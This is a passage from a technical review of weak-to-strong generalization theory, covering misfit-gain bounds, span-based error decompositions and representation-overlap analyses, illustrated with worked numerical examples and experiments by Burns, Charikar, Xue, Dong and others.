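Charikar and colleagues also ran two language tests. In one, smaller BERT models supervised BERT-base in scoring six aspects of English essays. In the other, eight models supervised CamemBERT-large in rating French reviews. Five were from the CamemBERT family and three from FlauBERT, a separate French family. Gain and misfit followed much the same trend as before, but they do not compare the same-family pairs in the French test with the mixed-family pairs.

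### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments train classifiers with cross-entropy, which the first theorem does not cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a wider class of losses, the Bregman divergences. Each comes from a convex function $\psi$ and measures how far $\psi$ rises above its own tangent line:

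$$D_\psi(a,b) = \psi(a) - \psi(b) - \psi'(b)(a-b)$$

Choosing $\psi(a)=a^2$ gives the squared difference. Another choice gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the true labels. All of these losses obey a version of the Pythagorean inequality, so the projection argument still works. For classification it gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(y,s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CE}(y,g) - \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$$

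This guarantee requires two departures from normal practice. The student must minimize $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$, with its own prediction first, whereas standard training puts the supervisor's label first. The student's class must also be convex, but ordinary classifiers with a single output layer do not form a convex class. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ output layers, which adds an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$ for $c$ classes. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models with ordinary cross-entropy, which does not meet these conditions. The guarantee also concerns loss, which can improve without any change in accuracy.

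In their experiments, the original GPT-2 supervised the medium, large and XL versions of GPT-2 on four language datasets, with 100 output layers per student. As the students got larger, misfit rose and test loss fell. The same happened on images, where AlexNet supervised two students with different architectures. But misfit was consistently larger than the gain. Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced much of the difference to realizability, because the strong models had noticeable test loss even when trained on true labels. When they replaced the true answers with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels, gain and misfit matched much more closely.

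In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) remove the convexity and realizability assumptions. Their inequality holds on average over the supervisors that training might have produced, with an explicit leftover term that vanishes when the student matches the average of all the supervisors that could have led to it. Such a student keeps only the errors that those supervisors share. In tests with GPT-2 and Qwen models, they fine-tuned several supervisors from the same pretrained model on separate data. Averaging these supervisors' labels lowered the student's loss, mostly by reducing variance. Averaging could not remove errors that came from the common pretraining, because every supervisor would make them.

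### Which errors the student copies

The original theorem gives only an upper limit on the student's error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact expression for this error when the student has a frozen representation and a linear output layer. Such a student can learn any weighted sum of the features in its representation, and the set of these sums is called the span. Any function can be split into a part inside the span and a part orthogonal to it.

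Write the supervisor's labels as $g = y + e$, where $e$ is its error. A student that fits these labels as closely as possible learns $y_{\text{in}} + e_{\text{in}}$, the inside parts of the truth and of the error. Its own error is therefore $e_{\text{in}} - y_{\text{out}}$. The two parts are at right angles, so their squares add:

$$\text{student error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|y_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{supervisor error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

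$$\text{gain} = \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2 - \|y_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

The student keeps the part of the supervisor's error that lies inside the student's span and removes the rest. It also cannot represent any part of the ground truth outside that span. When the ground truth lies entirely inside the span, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit, as in the projection proof.

The supervisor's origin affects the gain only through the split between $e_{\text{in}}$ and $e_{\text{out}}$, because $y_{\text{out}}$ depends on the student and the task. If both models learned the same features from the same text, errors built from those features fall inside the student's span, so the student copies them. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that, in the extreme case, if the student can learn the supervisor's function, it reproduces that function with no misfit and no gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization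 in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes the reverse case, where differences between the two representations keep the student from inheriting all of the supervisor's noise.

The formula makes precise the worry that shared features make errors easy to copy. It does not capture the opposite prediction, that shared features help the student work out the task from weak labels. With unlimited labels, the student learns $y_{\text{in}}$ in full under any supervisor, so any such benefit would have to come from limited data or from how training proceeds.

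A small example shows how much the direction of an error matters. Let $u$, $v$, $z$ and $w$ be independent features, each equal to +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so that they are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1. The student's span contains $u$ and $v$ but not $z$, and the true answer is $2u+v$. Three supervisors each have a squared error of 1. The first errs along $u$, the second along $z$, and the third along a mixture of the two, $0.6u+0.8z$.

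| Supervisor's error | Supervisor's labels | What the student learns | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $3u+v$ | $3u+v$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $z$ | $2u+v+z$ | $2u+v$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $0.6u+0.8z$ | $2.6u+v+0.8z$ | $2.6u+v$ | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but one student does no better than its supervisor and another makes no errors. If relatedness moves a supervisor's errors from $z$ towards $u$, it lowers the student's gain without changing the supervisor's accuracy.

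In this example, a strong ceiling trained on true labels would learn $2u+v$ exactly and make no errors, so its errors could not overlap with those of any of the three supervisors. Yet the student copies all of the first supervisor's errors and none of the second's. So even when finished models have a low error correlation, the student may still copy its supervisor's errors.

### A blind spot that both models share

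Suppose the true answer is $2u+v+0.5w$, where $w$ is outside the span of both models. None of the supervisors can express $w$, so their labels stay the same, and each student learns the same function as before. The missing term adds 0.25 to every error. The supervisors' errors rise from 1 to 1.25, and the students' errors become 1.25, 0.25 and 0.61. The misfits and the gains are both still 0, 1 and 0.64.

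The performance gap recovered (PGR) does not reveal the problem either. The strong ceiling also misses $w$, so its error is 0.25. The second student closes the whole gap of 1 in squared error between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 1 even though it is still wrong about $w$. In an experiment with true answers, the ceiling's own error would show that something was missing. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's check replaced the true answers with a strong model's predictions. Here, that would hide even the ceiling's error, because the strong model also misses $w$.

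The same reasoning applies to any blind spot. Li and Cai prove that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's error leaves every label and every trained student unchanged. More unlabelled inputs, or more students trained on the same labels, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. Error correlation between finished models is informative here, because errors that both models make even after training on true labels may come from a shared blind spot. The large overlaps between models from different companies suggest that using a supervisor from a different model family would often leave such blind spots in place.

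If the supervisor can express part of the truth that the student cannot, even the sign of the gain can be unknowable. In Li and Cai's example, translated into the features used above, the supervisor's labels are $2u+v+z$ and the student learns $2u+v$, so the misfit is 1. If the truth is $0.5u+z$, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the gain is −1, because the supervisor was right about $z$ and the student discarded it. If the truth is $-0.5u-z$, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, and the gain is 3. Without true labels, no method can guarantee better than even odds of telling whether the student improved.

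A modest number of true labels can settle that question. For this kind of student,

$$\text{gain} = \text{misfit} - 2\langle y,\; g-s\rangle$$

The only unknown is the average over inputs of the true answer times the difference between the supervisor's and student's predictions. A random sample of true answers can estimate it, and halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many answers. Li and Cai use such estimates to choose and weight several supervisors.

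### Does misfit explain the gain?

Misfit can be measured only after the student has trained, so it describes the result of training without explaining its cause. Charikar et al. propose using misfit to predict improvement without true labels, but this still requires a trained student. The cause must lie in which errors the student can express, and in later theoretical work Xue et al. and Dong et al. look for it in the two models' representations.

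A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues reversed the roles in their synthetic tests, so that the better model supervised the worse one, misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy as closely as it had matched the gain before. The same happened with the original roles when they cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer student then learned a worse representation than its two-layer supervisor, and disagreeing with the supervisor made it less accurate.

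Even a student that can express the truth may become less accurate than its supervisor if training does not fit the labels exactly. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the true answer is always 1 and training halves every label, as heavy regularization might. If the supervisor correctly answers 1, the student learns 0.5, so the misfit is 0.25 and the student's error is 0.25 higher than the supervisor's. If the supervisor answers 2, the student learns 1, so the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 1 lower. Misfit can be read as improvement only when there is separate reason to believe that the student is the better model and can express the truth.

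Another difficulty is that a capable enough student might fit all of the supervisor's errors. The more functions a student can express, the less of the supervisor's error lies outside its span. Fine-tuning a whole network also changes its representation and therefore its span, and a very large network may be able to express almost any pattern of labels. On this reasoning, misfit and gain should both disappear as students become more capable.

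Experiments have not shown this so far. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that misfit rose with student size in GPT-2 models. The second result is more surprising, because the span of a larger model's representations might be expected to contain that of a smaller model from the same family. But Mulgund and Pabbaraju penalized large weights in the output layers and say that their training objective was hard to minimize, so some of the misfit may come from incomplete fitting.

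Having too few weak labels could also stop a student from copying its supervisor. Xu and colleagues analyse a linear supervisor and a very large student trained with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. As the student grows, misfit falls towards $B(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the variance of the supervisor's weights and $\gamma$ is the number of weak labels divided by the number of those weights. If $B = 1$, the limit is 0.75 when $\gamma = 0.25$ and 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a similar effect without a ridge penalty or any difference in features. Its student can represent the same functions as its supervisor but has too few labels to reproduce the supervisor exactly. In such cases, related models can disagree despite having the same features, and more weak labels could reduce the disagreement.

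Li and Cai's formula for ridge regression suggests how shared features could still matter for a student that can express everything. Ridge regression keeps a fraction $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ of each component of the labels, where $\mu$ is the strength of that component in the student's representation and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the student keeps 90% of a component of strength 9 and about 9% of one of strength 0.1. It therefore copies most of a supervisor error that relies on a prominent feature, but little of one that relies on a faint feature. Shared pretraining would then increase copying if it made the same features prominent in both models.

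### A human in the supervisor's place

The theorem formally covers a human supervisor, because it makes no assumption about where the labels come from. But it does not estimate what share of a person's errors lies inside an AI system's span. Many might lie outside, because people do not reason with a language model's features. But the human mistakes that a model has learned to predict from text would lie inside the span, like the error along $u$ in the worked example, and a student that fits its labels closely would copy them.

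Researchers could test this where they have both human labels and true answers. They would fit the student's output layer to the difference between the two on each example, then check how well it predicts the differences on new examples. The better the prediction, the more of the human error the student can inherit. Charikar and colleagues, Mulgund and Pabbaraju, and Li and Cai used only models or synthetic functions as supervisors, so their results do not show how much human error a student can inherit.

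The inequality also averages over the same kinds of inputs that the supervisor labelled. People will want AI systems to carry out some tasks that people cannot judge, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those tasks, even if every assumption holds for the tasks people can label. An average can also hide rare, serious mistakes. A squared error of 100 on one input in 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the average, so a student could have a lower average error than its human supervisor and still fail badly in a few cases that the supervisor would have handled correctly.

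## Theories based on overlap between representations

The misfit theorem applies to any supervisor, so it has no term for what the supervisor learned in pretraining. Two theories from 2025 add such a term by comparing the features that the supervisor and the student use. One predicts better students when the supervisor's features cover more of what the student can learn, while the other predicts larger gains when the two sets of features differ. Shared pretraining probably makes the features more alike, so the theories at first seem to conflict on whether it helps.

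### What the supervisor's features leave out

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, freeze the weak and strong models' representations and train only a linear output layer on each, using ridge regression. They split each representation into two parts. The principal representation contains the directions whose statistics in the training sample closely match those in the whole population, usually the ones that vary most. The other directions vary little or resemble noise. An output layer can use them to memorize its training labels, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

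Let $y$ be the list of true answers on the student's $n$ training examples. Let $P_w$ be the operation that keeps the part of any list of $n$ answers that the supervisor can express through its principal representation, and let $P_s$ be the same operation for the student. The theory concerns the prediction gap, the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's.

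1. The supervisor trains on true answers and learns $P_w y$, so it misses $(I-P_w)y$.
2. The student trains on the supervisor's labels and learns $P_s P_w y$. The strong ceiling trains on true answers and learns $P_s y$.
3. The difference between the ceiling and the student is therefore $P_s(I-P_w)y$.

With enough data, this gives

$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\,y\|^2$$

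The gap is the part of the true answer that the student could have learned but the supervisor could not. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the gap is also the student's error.

In an example from Xue and colleagues, the true answer $y$ has variance 1 and the student has a feature equal to it. The supervisor's main feature is $\sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is unrelated to $y$ and also has variance 1. The supervisor's best prediction from this feature is $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$. Its mean squared error is 0.40, of which 0.4² = 0.16 is along $y$ and 0.24 is along $\zeta$. The student has no principal feature resembling $\zeta$, so it copies only the error along $y$, and its mean squared error is 0.16.

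This student also fits the supervisor's labels almost perfectly on its training examples, because it has many small noise features that it can use to memorize them. The $\zeta$ part of the error appears in its training predictions but disappears on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. It partly addresses the concern that a very large student would gain nothing because it could fit any pattern of labels. A student can match every weak label it trained on and still beat its supervisor on new examples, as long as the supervisor's errors fall outside the student's principal features.

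### A measure that needs no true answers

The prediction gap depends on the true answers, but Xue and colleagues use an upper limit that does not. It is based on the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list of labels. This factor is near 0 when the supervisor can express everything the student can, and near 1 when the supervisor completely misses some pattern that the student could learn. They computed it in three sets of experiments, each with one student and many supervisors.

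| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Trained part | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 two-layer transformers | Three molecular properties | Output layer | Same pretraining corpus |
| NV-Embed-v2, from Nvidia | 22 text-embedding models | Two sets of moral judgements | Output layer | Different developers |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model | One supervisor from Qwen, 27 from other developers |

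The 150 small transformers came in three widths and made between 1 and 50 passes through the pretraining corpus. The other two sets include 52 language models in total, counting the students. In all three sets, Xue and colleagues report a strong rank correlation between the measure and the student's error. The measure also captured differences that model size did not. Some narrow transformers produced better students than wider ones did, probably because they were pretrained for longer.

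The result for Qwen-7B is the most relevant to the experiments of Burns and colleagues because it involves fine-tuning whole models, but it also has the most caveats. Fine-tuning changes the representation, so Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' internal activations as a stand-in. They also tuned the measure's settings separately for each dataset and reported the best result, though the correlation was still about 0.6 with the worst settings they tried.

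Xue and colleagues' measure predicts the student's error, not its gain over the supervisor. A better supervisor usually covers more of the task and also produces a better student, so some of the correlation between the measure and the student's error may reflect how good the supervisors were. Xue and colleagues compared their measure with model size and the number of dimensions in the representation. Supervisor accuracy would have been a harder baseline to beat, though measuring it requires true answers.

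These experiments also cannot isolate the effect of family. The molecular models all share a corpus, and nearly all the language pairs are mixed. Xue and colleagues do not report same-family and mixed pairs separately, and with only one Qwen supervisor among 28, a separate figure would mean little. The experiments do show that the measure works both for models with a common corpus and for models from many developers. The measure would be hard to apply to a human supervisor because it requires the supervisor's internal vector for every example.

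### Why supervisor error can average out

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study a different source of error. They assume that both models have features good enough for the task, and that the supervisor errs because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. A supervisor trained on a different sample would make different errors. This sample-dependent error is called variance, and the error that remains on average over all such samples is called bias.

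The theory describes each model by its intrinsic dimension, the number of feature directions it needs to represent the task. This is often far smaller than the number of trainable parameters. Dong and colleagues measure the overlap between the two models by what they call the correlation dimension, the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the models' feature spaces. It is 0 if the spaces are at right angles and equals the smaller intrinsic dimension if one space contains the other.

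Their example is naming a car's brand from a photograph. The student uses the logo, which is simple, and the supervisor uses the car's shape, which is complicated. Noise in the supervisor's training labels makes it associate some shapes with the wrong brands. The resulting errors follow a consistent pattern across shapes but are scattered almost at random across logos, because cars with the same logo come in many shapes. The wrong labels therefore partly cancel out for the student, and do so more completely as labels are added. If the student used shapes too, it would learn the supervisor's errors, and extra labels would only repeat them.

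Let the supervisor train on $n$ true labels whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and let the student train on $N$ weak labels. The intrinsic dimensions are $d_w$ for the supervisor and $d_s$ for the student, and $d_{sw}$ is the overlap. For features with a normal distribution, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{supervisor variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\,d_w$$

$$\text{student variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d_{sw} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{sw})\right)$$

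The student inherits all the variance in the overlap but only a fraction $d_s/N$ of the variance outside it, and this fraction shrinks as the number of weak labels, $N$, grows.

Their simulations use $d_s = 100$ and $d_w = 200$, with overlaps including 10 and 90. Putting these values into the formulas gives the student's variance as a share of the supervisor's.

| Overlap | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels | Unlimited weak labels |
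|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.0% | 5% |
| 90 | 50.5% | 45.6% | 45% |

Ten times as many weak labels cut the student's variance by more than half when the overlap is low, but hardly reduce it when the overlap is high. The overlap also determines whether weak supervision works better than training the strong model directly on the supervisor's true labels. If the supervisor had 401 true labels, direct training on them would give the strong model a third of the supervisor's variance. With 10,000 weak labels, the student's variance is well below that level when the overlap is 10 and above it when the overlap is 90. In the simulations, too, a student with an overlap of 90 beat its supervisor but not the strong model trained directly on the true labels.

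However, the signal in the simulated task was very weak. The published settings imply that the true answer had a variance of about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for the label noise. In the low-overlap case, the supervisor's features missed roughly four-fifths of that signal. The simulations therefore confirm how noise passes from supervisor to student, but they hardly test whether a student can learn a task from a supervisor with very different features. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise to about the level of the error caused by the features' limitations, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

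### The face-age experiment

Dong and colleagues also tested the theory on UTKFace, 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with ages from 0 to 116. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model trained on pictures paired with text. The supervisors were five sizes of ResNet, an older type of image classifier. They kept all the representations frozen. PGR tended to be higher when the supervisor had a larger intrinsic dimension than the student, and when the overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension.

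The overlap figures do not support the second of these findings. CLIP's feature vectors have 768 entries, while those of the ResNets have 512 or 2,048, so Dong and colleagues used a random matrix to match their lengths. A random matrix does not depend on which ResNet feature corresponds to which CLIP feature, so it removes any real alignment between them. The published overlaps are almost exactly what unrelated features would give, which is the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the length of the shorter vector.

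| Supervisor | Intrinsic dimension (student: 443) | Published overlap | Product divided by shorter length | Overlap as share of supervisor's dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 194 | 167.6 | 167.9 | 86% |
| ResNet34 | 150 | 130.0 | 129.8 | 87% |
| ResNet50 | 522 | 301.1 | 301.1 | 58% |
| ResNet101 | 615 | 354.5 | 354.7 | 58% |
| ResNet152 | 589 | 339.9 | 339.7 | 58% |

The last column therefore reflects only the lengths of the vectors. The experiment compared two smaller ResNets with three larger ones, and the larger ones left the student closer to its ceiling. This fits the theory's account of intrinsic dimension but does not test its account of overlap. A second image experiment, on coloured handwritten digits, has the same problem.

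In another experiment on the same photographs, Dong and colleagues added random noise to the true ages, and PGR went up. This result does not depend on the overlap estimate, and it supports the claim that the student gains by averaging out noise the supervisor picked up from its labels.

A better test would compare what the two models can express on the same photographs. The operations $P_w$ and $P_s$ from Xue and colleagues allow this because both act on lists of labels for the same examples, even if the models' feature vectors differ in length. An experimenter could choose related and unrelated supervisors with equal accuracy and intrinsic dimension, then check whether the overlap predicts the gain.

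### Do the two theories conflict?

Xue and colleagues' formula and Dong and colleagues' formula both imply that a student gains nothing over its supervisor when the two have the same features and those features are fully used. In Xue and colleagues' formula, $P_s(I-P_w)$ is then zero, which predicts no gap between the student and its ceiling. The supervisor already matches that ceiling because it has learned everything the features allow. In Dong and colleagues' formula, the student does not improve on the supervisor because it inherits all of the supervisor's variance. It also stays below a ceiling trained on more true labels. Xue and colleagues' formula leaves out this gap because it assumes enough data for variance to be negligible.

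The theories differ more when the features overlap partially. In the earlier example, the student has a feature equal to the true answer. Let $\eta$ be the squared correlation between that feature and the supervisor's. The supervisor's limited feature causes an error of $1-\eta$, and the student copies a fraction $1-\eta$ of it. If the supervisor also had few training labels, which adds a random error of 0.10 along its feature, the student copies a fraction $\eta$ of that error. Greater overlap therefore reduces the share of the first error that the student copies and increases the share of the second. The table assumes unlimited weak labels and a perfect ceiling, and each arrow runs from the supervisor's error to the student's.

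| $\eta$ | Error from limited features | Error from limited labels | Total error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 → 0.16 | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 |

Performance gap recovered (PGR) rises with overlap while limited features cause most of the error, and falls once limited labels cause most of it. An experiment could find either trend, depending on why its supervisors are weak.

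But $\eta$ also changes how accurate the supervisor is, and this accounts for most of the apparent benefit of overlap. We can hold accuracy fixed by keeping the supervisor with $\eta = 0.6$, leaving out the random error, and changing only the student. We compare two students, both with a perfect ceiling. The first has the single feature $y$ and an error of 0.16, as before. The second also has $\zeta$ as a principal feature, so its features include everything the supervisor uses. It can express the supervisor's labels exactly, so it copies all of the supervisor's error and ends at 0.40, with no gain.

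Both theories predict that, at equal supervisor accuracy, a student gains less when it shares more of its supervisor's features. Testing this prediction about shared pretraining requires supervisors from different model families with matched accuracy.

### Accuracy and usefulness

Li and Cai show that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best choice, because the student removes some of a supervisor's errors and keeps others. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 4, all of it in a direction the student cannot express, and another has a squared error of 1, all of it in a direction the student can express. With unlimited labels and a perfect ceiling, the first supervisor's student has no error, while the second's has a squared error of 1.

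In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. More generally, they prove that if the ceiling's error is $A$ and the supervisor's is $E$, the student's error can be anywhere from $A$ to $A+E$, provided there are enough directions both inside and outside the student's span. Knowing how the errors of several supervisors correlate with one another does not narrow this range.

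That is a problem for the usual way of combining supervisors, which gives more weight to accurate ones and to ones whose errors differ from the rest. It may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out. In Li and Cai's simulations, a supervisor's accuracy and its usefulness to the student had a rank correlation of 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. Errors from shared pretraining might well be concentrated. But all of their experiments use synthetic data and linear students, so how often accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness in practice remains open.

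Unlabelled data cannot show which supervisor to trust. Suppose we add a second supervisor to the earlier example of a gain with an unknowable sign. The first supervisor's labels are still $2u+v+z$ and the second's are $-2u+v-z$, so their students learn $2u+v$ and $-2u+v$. If the truth is $0.5u+z$, the first student has a squared error of 4.25 and the second 8.25. If the truth is $-0.5u-z$, the errors are swapped. The labels and the students are the same in both cases, so only true answers can show which student is better. The best mixture gives the first supervisor a weight of 5/8 in the first case and 3/8 in the second. An equal mixture has a squared error 0.25 higher than the best mixture's in both cases, and no method without true answers can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

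Even a researcher who knows that every student can express the truth may not be able to tell which student is best. In that case, each student's gain over its supervisor equals its misfit, which the researcher can measure, but the supervisors' own errors remain unknown.

A few true answers help a great deal in deciding how to weight the supervisors. In Li and Cai's analysis, the expected loss from choosing the wrong weights is at most proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of true answers. This bound does not depend on the size of the student's representation, so choosing among five supervisors need not take more true answers for a very large student than for a small one, if the labels are equally noisy.

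This is compatible with the success of Xue and colleagues' measure, which ranks supervisors without using true answers, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the supervisors. Xue and colleagues assume that every supervisor learned from true answers through features that can be inspected, so its training already links it to the truth. Li and Cai find that knowing exactly how supervisors were trained can reduce the uncertainty and sometimes remove it. Nobody has such knowledge about a person, and for a fine-tuned language model it is only approximate.

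### Similar examples and the student's own pretraining

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain error correction using the labels of neighbouring examples rather than the supervisor's features. Neighbours are examples that are close in meaning, such as paraphrases of one review. Suppose the supervisor mislabels one review but correctly labels many of its paraphrases. If the student usually gives paraphrases the same answer, copying the mistake would make it get the paraphrases wrong too, and it would fit the weak labels worse overall. Training therefore favours the correct answer. This argument fails when the neighbours of wrongly labelled examples are mostly wrongly labelled too.

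They tested this on film reviews, using a simple rule with no pretraining as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on sentence vectors from a pretrained model. Among the negative reviews that received a label, the rule was wrong on 11% and the student on 4%. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong on 33% and the student on 35%, so there was no correction. The student figures are the worst of five training runs. Lang and colleagues also estimated how well correctly and incorrectly labelled reviews were connected through neighbours, and the connection was much weaker for the positive reviews.

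Shared pretraining is therefore not necessary for a student to correct its supervisor. The same example shows how shared features lead to copying. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that just counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words. A supervisor closely related to its student might cause a milder version of this problem. If both models place the same misleading examples close together, the supervisor's mistakes would cluster in the student's representation and have fewer correctly labelled neighbours.

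Shared pretraining is not sufficient either. Yao and colleagues trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using weak supervisors from the same two suites, such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The students predicted which of two replies people would judge more helpful or more harmless. Those from the earliest checkpoints, including about the first 15 for Pythia, essentially failed to beat their supervisors. Later students beat them, and accuracy then levelled off. An early Pythia student has the same architecture as its supervisor and was trained on the same corpus, but it has not yet learned enough to use the labels.

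Yao and colleagues also found that the student's accuracy closely followed how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from its representation. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation between stages. Some of this is expected, because the student itself was a linear layer on a frozen representation. Still, the finding means that an experiment on shared pretraining has to match the students' abilities as well as the supervisors' accuracy. Otherwise, a student from one family may gain more than one from another just because its pretraining taught it more about the task.

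## Experiments that change the supervisor's errors

Related and unrelated supervisors of equal accuracy are hard to find, but an experimenter can construct the errors instead. Changing a chosen set of true answers produces labels of any accuracy, with any pattern of mistakes. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran tests of this kind to learn what happens when the student can easily predict its supervisor's mistakes. The tests appear in an appendix to the paper that introduced the three-model procedure.

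### A supervisor built from the student's own features

The first test used SciQ, a set of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series over the questions and kept its internal vector for each one. Each weak supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first few entries of that vector. Its student was a probe that used more of them, so it could reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the extra entries zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with true answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

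The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

This fits Li and Cai's result that a linear student copies any error its features can express. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical study of linear regression, reaches the same conclusion. Both results are for squared error, so they apply only approximately to these classifiers.

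Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisors' labels with true answers, flipping some at random until the labels were only as accurate as the supervisors'. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves, because random errors matter less when a student has many labels for similar questions. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong at random, and the student gives every question in a group of similar questions the group's majority label. It is right 70% of the time with one label per group, 84% with five and 98% with 25. If the supervisor gets all the questions in a group wrong for the same reason, extra labels make no difference.

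They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 entries. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips, averaging out the random errors and keeping the predictable ones. In a separate attempt to improve training, Burns and colleagues added random noise to ordinary weak labels. The students imitated the labels less well, especially early on, but ended up no more accurate.

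The supervisor and student in the first test share more than any real pair of models because their features come from the same network with the same weights. A small and a large model from one family compute different vectors. The test therefore shows how bad copying can get when features overlap completely, but it gives little evidence of how much a typical same-family pair loses.

### Six label sets with the same error rate

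The second test covered several language datasets. For each one, Burns and colleagues made five artificial label sets with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor, and compared them with that supervisor's own labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | The ones the small model got wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | The questions with the most characters |
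| Shortest prompt | The questions with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling unconfident | The questions on which the strong ceiling was least sure |
| Ceiling confidently correct | The questions the strong ceiling got right with the most confidence |

PGR varied widely between the label sets, even though all were equally accurate. Students trained on a real weak supervisor's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. With the longest-prompt labels, students began to learn the errors much sooner. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

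The errors in the longest-prompt set are easy to copy because one rule describes them all. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a student can fit every label by answering correctly and then reversing its answer on the longest 30% of questions. It would score 70%, the same as its supervisor. More labels would only make the rule clearer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves that, in a simplified model, training on biased weak labels does not converge on the true answer.

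Whether a student picks up such a rule may also depend on how closely it is related to its supervisor. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses supervisors that have learned a misleading association between the answer and some group of examples. One term in its formula for the student's error is smaller when the two models encode the group less similarly, so a less closely related student should inherit less of the association. This is a theoretical result about fine-tuned models, and the six label sets can't test it because they never change the student's relation to a supervisor.

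The two sets based on the ceiling's confidence show how error correlation may fail as a warning sign. In the unconfident set, the wrong labels fall on the questions the strong model is most likely to get wrong, so the errors overlap heavily. In the confidently correct set, the errors do not overlap at all, because the ceiling answers all the mislabeled questions correctly. These labels could still do a lot of harm, because they contradict the strong model on questions it answers confidently and correctly, and a student that represents its own confidence could learn to reverse its answers on such questions.

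*SIMIT* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text on examples they generate themselves, offers a way to put a number on this alignment. Let $L$ be 1 when a label is wrong and $M$ be 1 when the model is wrong on that question. The measure is

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,M)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} = P(L=1 \mid M=1) - P(L=1 \mid M=0)$$

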